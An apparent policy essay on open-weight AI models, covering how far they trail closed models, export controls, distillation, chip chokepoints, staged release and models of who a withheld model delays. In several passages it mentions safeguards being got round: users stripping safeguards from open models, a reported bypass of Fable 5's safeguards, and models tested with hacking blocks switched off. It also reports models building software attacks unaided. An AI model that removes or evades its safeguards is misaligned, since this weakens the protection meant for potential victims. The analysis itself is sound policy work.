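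Users gain a good deal from having the weights. A hospital can run the model on its own machines, so no patient data goes to the developer. A company can adapt the model to its work and rely on it staying the same, whereas the developer of a closed model may change or retire it at any time. Researchers can study the model's internals, which some safety research requires. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, used an earlier GLM model to investigate a break-in involving OpenAI's models, after safeguards had prevented leading American models from helping.

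### From the LLaMA leak to the 2025 export rule

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later somebody posted the weights online for anyone to download. Websites removed some copies at Meta's request, but others remained. The leak showed that a developer who wants to keep weights private has to guard against both theft and leaks by people it trusts with them. That July, Meta deliberately published the weights of the next version.

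President Biden then asked the Commerce Department whether the government should restrict open weights. One of the department's agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), replied in July 2024. It considered marginal risk, the harm a technology adds beyond what existing alternatives already allow. A model that explains how to make a poison adds little risk if a library book explains it equally well. NTIA concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights, but did not rule out restrictions on later models. It recommended that the government keep collecting evidence and prepare to act on it, whereas some people think the spread of the models has already decided the question.

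In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the first American export rule on model weights. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 calculations but exempted all published weights. The largest open model Meta had released by then had taken about 3.8 × 10^25 calculations, a little over a third of the limit. The rule also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, because a foreign buyer who could not get the closed model would download the open one instead. As open models improved, the rule would have covered fewer closed models.

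Officials said that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks for now. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply, and kept separate controls on chips.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The usual way to measure how far behind an open model is starts with its score on some test. The researcher then looks for the first closed model that scored at least as well:

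lag = date the open weights came out − date the first closed model reached that score

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag between open and closed models with an index that combines many general tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. The first closed model to reach that level, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, came out 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December no open model had beaten Kimi, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

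The length of the lag also depends on the starting date chosen. As Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot had offered the model through its own service since 23 October, and measured from that day the lag was only 52 days. In the 12 days before it released the weights, Moonshot could still have withdrawn the model.

A three-month lag also does not mean that an open model will match today's best closed model in three months. That model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on 3 December, and nobody knows when an open model will reach that score. The method counts only publicly available closed models. Companies may have had equally good models in private for some time, in which case the open models were further behind than they look.

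AISI measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cybersecurity. It gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. The easiest suited someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, and the hardest suited an expert with at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Another Chinese open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was five months behind.

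AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

The open models were also much cheaper at advertised prices. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. The gap was wider between DeepSeek V4-Pro, at $0.28, and Opus 4.5, at $12.50. An attacker who waits a few months for an open model may also pay less to use it.

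AISI cautioned that its simulated networks had no defenders and were too few to be as informative as the short tasks. When a model got stuck, AISI could not tell whether it lacked hacking skill or had lost track of a long plan. AISI had not tried hard to get the best performance from the open models, so it had probably underestimated them slightly. It also warned that the results did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April.

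In October, the research group Epoch AI put the best open model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind closed models on Epoch's own cybersecurity index (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Anthropic's researchers found that GLM-5.3 could build complete working attacks on software without human help, an ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had been the first to show about five months earlier (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic sells a competing closed model, but the finding does little to flatter the company, which had held Mythos Preview back from general release to give defenders a head start.

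Published estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in late 2026 range from about three to seven months. They differ partly because Raschka and Epoch AI measured different abilities in different models, and because Moonshot had not yet published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights when Epoch AI did its analysis. But estimates can differ almost as much for a single model. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, also examined GLM-5.2, and *How far behind is open-source AI?* matched it to closed models on another general index.

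| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it matched | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index, *How far behind is open-source AI?* | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short cybersecurity tasks, AISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity, CAISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| General ability, CAISI | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Simulated network attack, AISI | Claude Opus 4.5 | almost 7 months |

Findings from Raschka and Epoch AI suggest that open models are weaker at hacking than at other things, but CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2. The measured lag seems to depend at least as much on the choice of test as on the subject. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months when the questions were public, but eight to ten months when they were private. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes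 it look better than it is.

I would not put much weight on any single figure, or on a claim that the gap is steadily closing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a general lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. But all the recent estimates are well under a year, and a government planning a restriction can rely on that more safely than on the exact number.

### Recalling, releasing and training

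For a government, restricting open models could mean recalling a model that is already public, stopping a developer from publishing the next one, or stopping a developer from training it at all.

A government cannot recall a released model, because one surviving copy can supply everybody else. It can at most make the model harder to find and use. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that this would achieve a lot, because most people get weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on computers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and an American ban could reach all of these.

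MacCarthy has a point about the largest models. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, it would need 550 gigabytes of memory, over 20 times what a gaming chip with 24 gigabytes can hold. Anyone without that much hardware would have to rent it. But they could rent it abroad, or wait, since models small enough for a gaming chip have been catching up with the frontier within a year. A ban of this kind would stop nearly every law-abiding company and probably many casual criminals, but it would do much less to stop a foreign intelligence service or a well-funded gang.

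Preventing the next release is more realistic, because few developers can train a model near the frontier and governments know who they are, but these developers are in different countries. Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December. Two days later, Ergo was the best American open model, at a level closed models had reached 177 days earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model in the world, was only 93 days behind closed models. If the United States had banned Amazon from publishing Ergo, Kimi would still have been available, so by this measure attackers would have lost nothing.

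A decision by Moonshot or the Chinese government would have mattered more. Without Kimi, the best open model would have been at least as good as Ergo, so withholding Kimi's weights would have set open models back by at most 84 days (177 − 93), a modest delay. A longer delay would require several developers in at least two countries to withhold their weights at the same time.

Beijing and Chinese developers might restrict access to their models for their own reasons. In a November 2026 report, the chairmen of two US House committees cited reports that Beijing had considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They added that some Chinese developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. MacCarthy hopes that the US and Chinese governments can agree on narrow dangers such as biological weapons. He thinks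 the United States would have more leverage in such talks if it required foreign models, open or closed, to pass its safety checks before entering the American market.

The chokepoint for training is chips and the computing power they provide. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The House Select Committee on China argues that Chinese companies still cannot make the most advanced chips in the quantity or quality they need, which holds back their models. The committee also criticizes gaps in American policy and enforcement.

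*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before American prosecutors broke it up. At about $30,000 each, that is roughly 5,000 chips, enough for serious work but far fewer than the hundreds of thousands in the largest computing clusters. Any smuggling that prosecutors haven't detected would add to that total.

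Gomes also points to R1, an open model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek trained it under severe chip restrictions and claimed it could rival the leading closed models. GLM-5.3 is a more recent example, since its developer, Z.ai, is on the American government's list of companies that face special export restrictions. Both models show that chip controls have not kept Chinese developers from getting close to the frontier. The controls may still have had an effect, because nobody knows how close these companies would be with as many chips as they wanted.

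### How distillation weakens the controls

A developer with fewer chips can save effort by distillation, which means sending a stronger model many questions and training its own model to give similar answers. The developer does not need the stronger model's weights, so every closed model sold to the public is a possible source of training data for an open one.

The House chairmen say federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which hide where requests come from, to collect answers from American models. President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. He has also accused Moonshot of having access to restricted Nvidia chips.

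The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a test that might support the accusation about distillation. AISI and CAISI asked models to exploit 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The leading American models, tested with their blocks on advanced hacking requests switched off, gained full control in 20 cases. Kimi K3 did so in none, although it did well on general tests. Anthropic normally blocks such requests, so a model trained mainly on Claude's answers would have seen few examples of hacking.

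The explanation is plausible, but the test result could also mean that Moonshot put less effort into hacking. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 do not fit the same pattern, because that model was closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than in general ability. GLM-5.3 does not fit it either. Z.ai probably had few chances to copy Mythos Preview's answers, since Anthropic had let only selected defenders use it, but Z.ai still produced a model with a similar ability within months.

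Moonshot denies that distillation explains its progress, which it credits to its own changes in model design. The Chinese commentator Zongming She adds that K3.1 Pro improved on K3 after American companies had tightened their defences against distillation (佘, *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, 2026). This is decent evidence that Moonshot can make progress without new answers from American models. It is weaker evidence that distillation never mattered, because Moonshot may have got past the defences or could have kept answers it had collected earlier.

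The dispute matters for policy because the two explanations call for different responses. If open models depend heavily on distillation, closed developers can make them lag further behind by policing customers or keeping their best models off the market. If open models depend mostly on Chinese engineers' own ideas, those measures will achieve little, and only chip controls or an agreement with China could substantially delay the next release.

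### American policy in 2026

In 2026 the Trump administration set up a voluntary review of the most capable AI models before their release. MacCarthy thinks companies that refuse still risk export controls or some other penalty. The government has published little about the review, but MacCarthy reports that it apparently leaves out open-weight models. Some officials had wanted to restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for distillation, but the chip maker Nvidia and a group representing smaller technology companies campaigned against that. MacCarthy agrees with them that a general ban would be a terrible idea, but thinks exempting open models from the review goes too far, since an open model can be as dangerous as a closed one.

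The exemption is hard to defend on grounds of risk. Review before release matters more for open models because, unlike closed models, their developers cannot correct them afterward if the reviewers missed something. Users can remove whatever safeguards the reviewers approve, which is a good reason to test an open model without them and ask what it can do for someone who wants to misuse it. It does not make review pointless, as defenders of the exemption usually argue. In August, Axios reported that the administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models after all.

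The House chairmen were more worried about dependence. Their committees questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, one in an assistant for guests and hosts and another to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. It also reports that DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one of them could take six months.

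Both companies run the models in the United States, and the committees accept that this greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. Neither has paid a Chinese developer anything, so sales figures would not show how widely American companies use these models. The chairmen fear a repeat of the Huawei case, in which American telephone companies kept buying Huawei's cheap equipment after Congress had warned against it. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove the equipment. Models could be harder to remove, because companies can rename them, modify them and build them into other products.

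Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports the chairmen's warning that removing Chinese models later would take years and cost taxpayers billions. The chairmen want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models that companies could use instead.

These recommendations could work well against dependence, because the companies concerned obey the law and would switch if they had a good alternative. They would not stop a criminal from downloading GLM-5.3, and a successful programme of American open models would give criminals more models to choose from. The chairmen also warn about the spread of hacking ability, but most of their remedies for Chinese influence would not reduce that spread.

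### Does restricting open models move the risk elsewhere?

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, thinks restrictions on open models could make everyone less safe. If people cannot get these models legally and have no supervised alternative, Gomes expects some to use them secretly and others to turn to suppliers that Western regulators cannot reach. Governments would then know less about who was using AI and for what.

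Gomes is also concerned about fairness. Only 39 countries have public cloud computing centres, and only 30 of those offer the chips AI needs. A country without them can still download a small open model and adapt it to its own language and laws. Without that option, it would have to send its data to a foreign company and accept that company's terms. Anyone who considers the harms of restriction only in the United States or Europe will miss this one.

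The evidence for displacement is weaker. Besides chip smuggling, Gomes cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity managers in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their employer had banned. Like a jump in sales of virtual private networks, this is evidence of evasion but doesn't measure how many people stopped using what was banned. The survey also covered public AI tools in general, and employees who ignore a workplace rule are very different from people planning a cyberattack.

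Özcan and colleagues want developers to release models in tiers. A developer would publish a model's weights only with credible evidence that the risks were manageable, and would otherwise give more limited access. They do not think the absence of a catastrophe so far shows that open models are safe, because the models keep getting more capable and nobody can undo a release. They also want governments to prepare society for the models that are released.

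Tiered release has a weakness that its proponents acknowledge. Companies share no common standard, so one can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Tiered release therefore helps most when the model would be the most dangerous one available. The first developer to reach a new ability can delay its spread by holding back, but the fifth changes very little by doing so. For a similar reason, the withdrawn export rule exempted closed models that were weaker than the best open one.

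The two positions are closer than they appear. Gomes objects to restriction without a supervised alternative, and Özcan and colleagues would still publish many models. They differ mainly on where to put the control. Gomes prefers to leave the weights free and build checks into the chips, which could record training runs or limit how much computing an unapproved user can do. This approach would depend on the same chip makers as export controls. Chips that people already own would remain unchecked until they wore out. A government able to see what every new chip is doing could also use that power for much more than AI safety.

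## Policy once a dangerous capability is spreading

Restricting open-weight models can probably delay the spread of a dangerous capability by months, but can't stop it permanently. Governments therefore have to decide how much effort to put into lengthening the delay and how much into preparing for the capability to spread. People who agree that AI could help terrorists still disagree sharply about how to divide that effort.

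### The case for nonproliferation

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the fullest case for keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands. They worry most about "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Large countries can deter one another with threats, but rogue actors are less predictable, so the aim is to limit what they can do.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments treat advanced AI chips much as they treat enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming the chips and the buyer, inspectors would visit data centres, and officials would confirm that owners had scrapped their obsolete chips. A chip could also estimate its location by timing signals from several known points, and shut down if somebody had moved it to the wrong country.

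They also want AI companies to guard model weights against terrorists and disloyal employees. They do not expect companies to keep out the best foreign intelligence services, and think trying would drive away the foreign researchers American companies depend on. They say developers of closed models should block dangerous requests and check the identity of customers, such as virologists, who have a good reason to make such requests.

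One proposal for open-weight models is an international agreement not to publish any model with the abilities of an expert virologist. Its proponents consider publication potentially far worse than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely than a superpower to build a biological weapon. An engineered disease would endanger both China and the United States, which gives them a reason to cooperate on this even while they compete in other areas.

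This proposal is narrower than a ban on open models, and it concerns a harm so large that even a restriction that sometimes fails could be worth having. The comparison with uranium is less convincing. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its performance. That is a good reason to think a terrorist group could not train a leading model, but it is not a good reason to think the group would be unable to run a published one.

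### Using the delay

In her reply, Toner accepts most of the premises behind the case for preventing access. She agrees that AI may soon make it much easier to attack power grids or create biological weapons, that somebody will try, and that society is not ready. She disagrees that preventing access is the only remedy, because it means trying to keep a fixed level of capability out of reach while the cost of reaching it keeps falling. But she also criticises open-source advocates who think they have won the argument once they have shown that restriction would fail, because the danger would remain.

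Toner's alternative is to use the adaptation buffer, the months between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability. During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. They can warn the operators of power grids and water systems, build the new abilities into defensive software, and plan how to recover from a large attack. Against biological weapons, they can stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring, and develop treatments that work against many pathogens. She is not an expert in either field and offers these only as examples.

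Toner describes two ways to lengthen the buffer, the time defenders have to prepare before a dangerous capability spreads. One is for developers to continue keeping their most advanced models private for a while, which she supports. The other is to forecast dangerous capabilities earlier. If a closed model first shows an ability in January and an open model matches it in May, defenders have four months. If the open model's developer waits until July, they have six. But if tests the previous July had shown that the ability was coming, defenders would have had ten months without anyone delaying a release. Toner thought there was already such a warning for models that help novices make known pathogens.

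Anthropic tried to create such a buffer when it released Mythos in April 2026. Through Project Glasswing, it at first gave the model only to selected companies that run critical infrastructure, so that they could find and fix their own flaws. An open model could build similar attacks about five months later. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), organisations often could not keep up with the flaws already reported to them, so finding flaws was not the main difficulty, and Mythos could find many more. Meanwhile, the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. A developer can evidently create a buffer, but there is much less evidence that defenders used this one well.

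Toner doubts that her strategy would be enough if AI progressed very quickly. Several new dangers could then arrive within a few years, perhaps alongside economic upheaval, and each buffer could be too short for the necessary work. Someone might also discover a technique that suddenly makes publicly available models much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to get more out of a model without retraining it, such as giving it better tools or more computing time for each answer. In one case, a new way of using that extra time let a small open model, Qwen3-4B, perform about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Such techniques are cheap compared with training, and anyone can use them once they are published.

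Toner also limits her argument to people misusing AI. Societies have often adapted to dangerous new tools used by people, but they have no experience with machines that are more capable than humans and might act against them. She is much less confident that societies could adapt to such machines.

The two sides are closer than the exchange suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues end their chapter on nonproliferation by saying that it is not a permanent solution but gives policymakers time to build resilience, although Toner reads them as wanting to prevent access indefinitely. She has also found in conversation that people who advocate nonproliferation often want a delay of a year or two. The two sides still disagree about how much chip monitoring is acceptable in return for the delay, and whether governments should focus mainly on the delay or on building defences.

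### Reducing harm from a capability people already have

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues propose a systematic way to look for defences. They take as given which AI capabilities exist and who has them, and ask how else society could reduce the harm. They compare this with climate policy, which includes cutting emissions and preparing for the warming that happens anyway.

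In their account, harm follows a chain of five steps: a developer creates a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Restrictions on AI models act on the first two steps. Avoidance makes dangerous use harder or riskier for the user, defence stops a dangerous use from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage when one succeeds.

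Bernardi and colleagues apply this to election manipulation, cyberterrorism and loss of control to AI decision-makers, but it works equally well for biological weapons. Suppose an open-weight model can tell a novice how to make a dangerous virus. The novice still needs physical DNA, which laboratories commonly order from specialist companies. A company can practise avoidance by comparing each order with known pathogen sequences, checking who the customer is, and refusing suspicious orders. Protective equipment is a defence, because it makes a release less likely to infect anyone. Disease monitoring and rapid treatment are remedies, because they limit an outbreak that has already begun.

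No single measure has to be close to perfect. Imagine 100 attempted attacks, each of which would otherwise cause an equally large outbreak. Screening stops 60 of them, defences stop half of the remaining 40, and rapid treatment halves the damage from the 20 outbreaks that follow. The damage left is

0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10

or a tenth of the original, so the combined efficacy is 90%. This is optimistic, because it assumes that each measure works equally well on whatever gets past the one before. An attacker clever enough to get round the screening may also choose a pathogen that is harder to treat.

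Goemans and colleagues report that the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders. This gives suppliers a commercial reason to screen, but an attacker without federal funding can still buy from one that doesn't. Closing that gap would take a rule that applies to the sellers, preferably in every country with a large synthetic DNA industry.

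Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeating cycle in which a society assesses a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and measures how well it works. They define resilience as the capacity to keep doing this. The cycle can be very slow, as when societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

The last part of the cycle has received the least attention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists DNA screening as an example of resilience, but calls current efforts as a whole "uneven and largely untested". The 60% in the example is a placeholder, and somebody still has to measure the real figure, perhaps by paying trusted experts to try to get dangerous orders past the suppliers.

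### Ordinary policy or extraordinary measures

The journalist Derek Thompson doubts that ordinary policy can deal with risks like these. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's Knight First Amendment Institute essay, he thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because even its developers do not know what a new model will be able to do, and because it could quickly become dangerous in many fields. He thinks this justifies extraordinary regulations, including some that bar companies from selling products the government considers too dangerous.

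Thompson is right to worry about surprises. A government cannot prepare a specific defence against an ability nobody has foreseen, as it can when it stockpiles masks for a pandemic it expects. Withholding a new model from the market until experts have tested it gives some protection against both familiar and unexpected dangers, but only until someone else releases an equally capable model.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply that extraordinary interventions have extraordinary downsides, and give three signs that an intervention is extraordinary. The first is that the government acts on a harm it anticipates rather than one that has already occurred. The second is that the burden falls on people not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse. The third is that officials bypass the normal process of government, for example by declaring an emergency. The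 more of these signs an intervention shows, the stronger its justification must be.

They are open to some restrictions. They consider voluntary testing before release a mild measure that could give defenders useful time. They consider chip export controls a modest measure, but doubt that these do much to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading.

In June 2026, shortly after Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with extra safeguards, Amazon warned officials of a way around those safeguards. The White House then placed both models under export controls that applied to all foreign nationals. Complying was so complicated that Anthropic withdrew both models. The Stimson Center notes that the administration and Anthropic had recently clashed over military use of AI, so people had reason to wonder whether the order was only about safety.

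The test is useful for comparing restrictions, but it separates restriction from resilience less neatly than Kapoor and Narayanan suggest. A law requiring companies to screen DNA orders also has the first two marks, since it anticipates an attack and burdens companies that have done nothing wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan write that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies. That may be so, but DNA suppliers, hospitals and taxpayers would still pay for it. Waiting for demonstrated harm is often sensible when a technology's damage can be repaired, but it is a poor rule for preventing a pandemic.

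The best argument for resilience is that nonproliferation is brittle. Nonproliferation relies on a single barrier, which a cheaper way of training models could suddenly break. The damage would then be worse in a country that had neglected its other defences. Resilience spreads protection across many organisations, so one failure matters less.

Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have invested too little in resilience. It requires new laws, money, cooperation between agencies and help for thousands of local organisations, and they do not think the American federal government is good at any of this. By contrast, the president can restrict a few AI companies without waiting for Congress, and it feels fair to burden the companies that created the risk.

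This admission gives Thompson's side a good reply, because defences that no government pays for protect nobody. A fair comparison should weigh the restriction a government would actually enforce against the defences it would fund. The Stimson Center argues that efforts to limit access take money and attention that should go to security. That is plausible, but alarm about a powerful model can also persuade politicians to fund defences, and the events of 2026 do not show which effect is larger.

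### Who has to wait when a developer withholds a model

A delay helps most when it slows attackers more than defenders, which may not happen. A foreign intelligence service can steal a model's weights, copy its abilities through distillation, or buy access through an intermediary, while a small hospital can do none of these. A closed model's safeguards can also delay defenders in an emergency, as they did when Hugging Face investigated its break-in.

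In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) models how long groups without access to a withheld AI model take to obtain an adequate substitute. Commey assumes that each group has a constant acquisition rate, λ, which is its chance of obtaining a substitute per unit of time, so its average wait is 1/λ years. The illustrative rates are 0.95 per year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years.

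The next step is to put a value on access, counting early years more heavily than later ones. With a discount rate ρ, a year of access that begins t years from now counts for roughly e^(−ρt) of a year today. A group that obtains a substitute at time T and keeps it forever has discounted access of

e^(−ρT) / ρ

Since T is random, we need the average of e^(−ρT), which for a constant acquisition rate is

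∫ λe^(−λt) e^(−ρt) dt = λ / (λ + ρ)

with the integral running from zero to infinity. The group's expected discounted access, A, is therefore

A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

Commey uses a discount rate of 0.35, but a lower rate of 0.10 makes the numbers easier to follow. At that rate, someone who has the AI model from the first day has 1/0.10 = 10 discounted years of access. If the developer withholds the model, sophisticated adversaries still have 0.95 / (0.10 × 1.05) = 9.05 discounted years, and defenders have 0.70 / (0.10 × 0.80) = 8.75. The adversaries therefore have about 0.30 more discounted years of access than the defenders.

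| Group | Acquisition rate | Discounted years if withheld | Years added by immediate release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 9.05 | 0.95 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 8.75 | 1.25 |
| Casual misusers | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Release adds more access for defenders than for sophisticated adversaries, but it can still do net harm, because a year of access may be worth more to an attacker than to a defender. With these figures, release makes things worse if a year of adversary access causes more than about 1.3 times the harm that a year of defender access prevents, even before counting anyone else.

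The last row of the table, for casual misusers, matters more. They would not steal a model or evade a developer's checks, but they might download one that was free and easy to use. If withholding the model keeps it from them completely, releasing it gives them access for the full ten years, over ten times what release adds for sophisticated adversaries. Commey also accounts for the fact that a published model cannot be recalled, which could make release worse still.

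The ten-year figure holds only if nobody else publishes a comparable model. If another developer will do so in four months, releasing this one now gives casual misusers only about four months of extra access. A foreign open model would also reach adversaries and defenders on the same day, whereas Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute independently. The adversaries' advantage could therefore be much smaller than 0.30 years. Commey acknowledges that the analysis leaves out such shared events.

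### Giving defenders a head start

A developer can also give the model to selected defenders first and publish it later, so that they have time to protect themselves. Having the model is not enough, though. They must use it to find flaws and then install the fixes before adversaries obtain a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protection at a rate μ, adversaries find substitutes at the rate λ, and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of success is

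P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The first factor is the chance that defenders would win the race if it went on forever. The second is the chance that either side finishes before the public release. With μ = 2, which means an average deployment time of six months, λ = 0.95 and a head start of six months,

P = 2 / 2.95 × (1 − e^(−1.475)) ≈ 0.52

Extending the head start to a year would raise the chance from 52% to 64%. Keeping the six months but doubling the speed of deployment would raise it to 74%, so helping defenders install fixes faster can help more than giving them more time. If adversaries needed only four months on average to find a substitute, the chance would fall to 37%.

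In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse run with private companies, which could help with this. It checks reports of flaws found with AI and passes the most urgent to the organisations that need to fix them. But according to Commey, the announcement included no figures on how quickly those organisations had fixed flaws.

The 52% is the chance that one typical defender is protected in time, so it does not show that the developer should publish after six months or should have published immediately. If a hundred hospitals each had that chance, about 48 would still be unprotected when either the adversaries or the public got the model, and a criminal needs only one of them. Publishing on the first day would give casual misusers the model before any hospital had installed a fix.

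Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing the model's weights with safeguards was best in 44% of the combinations. Giving defenders a head start was best in 31%, keeping the model closed in 18%, and publishing it with minimal restrictions in 7%. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. With wider ranges, keeping the model closed was best in 32%.

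Whether keeping the model closed is the best policy depends partly on how much casual misuse is assumed. It was best in only 2.5% of cases when casual misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, compared with 38% in the highest quarter. Safeguards on an open model can be useful even though experts can remove them, because many casual misusers will not bother to do so.

### Chokepoints beyond the model

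After a model is published, a government can still regulate what people need to run it or to carry out an attack. The largest open models need hardware that most people would have to rent. Goemans and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could verify their customers and look for suspicious patterns, such as a sudden burst of computing combined with an automated warning about dangerous content. They admit that privacy law and cost are serious obstacles, and that an attacker's use might not stand out. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export-Control the Future* also favours security measures where people use AI, including in cloud services and through identity checks, over relying mainly on chip controls. These measures would not affect a small model running on someone's own laptop.

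Websites that distribute models are another chokepoint. In November 2026 Z.ai and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which offers guidance to developers of the most capable open models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) describe distribution websites and the companies that deploy the models as the main places where control is still possible. They also note that when somebody modifies a model and uploads the new version, the original restrictions on its use often disappear.

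Other chokepoints do not depend on AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends preparing for biological, chemical and cyber threats by examining supply chains before an incident as well as the response after it. A DNA supplier that refuses a dangerous order stops the attacker whether the instructions came from an open model, a closed model or a textbook.

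A hacker needs no physical supplies comparable to those for a biological attack, so the last barrier is usually the target's own security. This difference affects where a government should spend its money. Controlling supplies is unusually valuable against biological attacks because outbreaks are so hard to stop. Hacking offers less to control beforehand, but defenders can fix a flaw before anyone exploits it, and a good backup can undo much of the damage.

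### A procedure for deciding

A government or developer can combine these ideas into a procedure for deciding what to do about a capability such as building working attacks on software without human help.

Policymakers should first name the capability and the people who might use it. "Cyber risk" is too broad, because a model that explains a known flaw is much less worrying than one that finds and exploits a new one. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and well-resourced actors with abilities close to those of an AI company. They warn against assessing each group separately, because a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else. Testers should therefore find out what ordinary users could do with the modified version. The list of users should also include defenders, such as hospitals and the companies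 that write their software.

The next step is to estimate how long the proposed restriction would delay each group, given what it could get anyway. The delay may be close to zero for an intelligence service, while a criminal gang may have to wait until someone publishes a comparable open model, which recent measurements put at three to seven months after the best closed models. If such a model is already available, withholding another one delays hardly anybody. Commey points out that nobody has measured how long different groups take to obtain substitutes, so it is better to use a range and check whether the decision changes within it.

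Policymakers should then list the chokepoints further down the chain and ask who could strengthen each one before the delay ends. If hospitals need a year to update their systems and the restriction will last five months, the delay is useful but not enough on its own. The government could pay for faster repairs, disconnect the most vulnerable equipment from the internet, or make sure that hospitals can keep treating patients when their computers fail. If nobody is willing to pay for any of these measures, the restriction mainly postpones the attacks.

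Tse and colleagues sort the possible decisions into three zones. In the green zone the developer publishes the weights, in the yellow zone it releases the model in stages or to approved users, and in the red zone it suspends the release. A model's zone depends partly on how well society can withstand its misuse, so a model that is too dangerous to publish this year may be acceptable after hospitals have improved their security. But measuring a society's resilience is a new field. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) treats resilience as something researchers must infer from other capacities and resources, so a developer that wants to publish has plenty of room to judge society ready.

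The guidance's example of a staged release is Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Selected security partners tested the model first, then more customers got access through Z.ai's service, and the company published the weights last. This gave defenders some time but did not keep the capability from attackers, since the published model could still build complete attacks. Z.ai helped write the guidance and has a commercial interest in showing that careful developers can publish powerful models.

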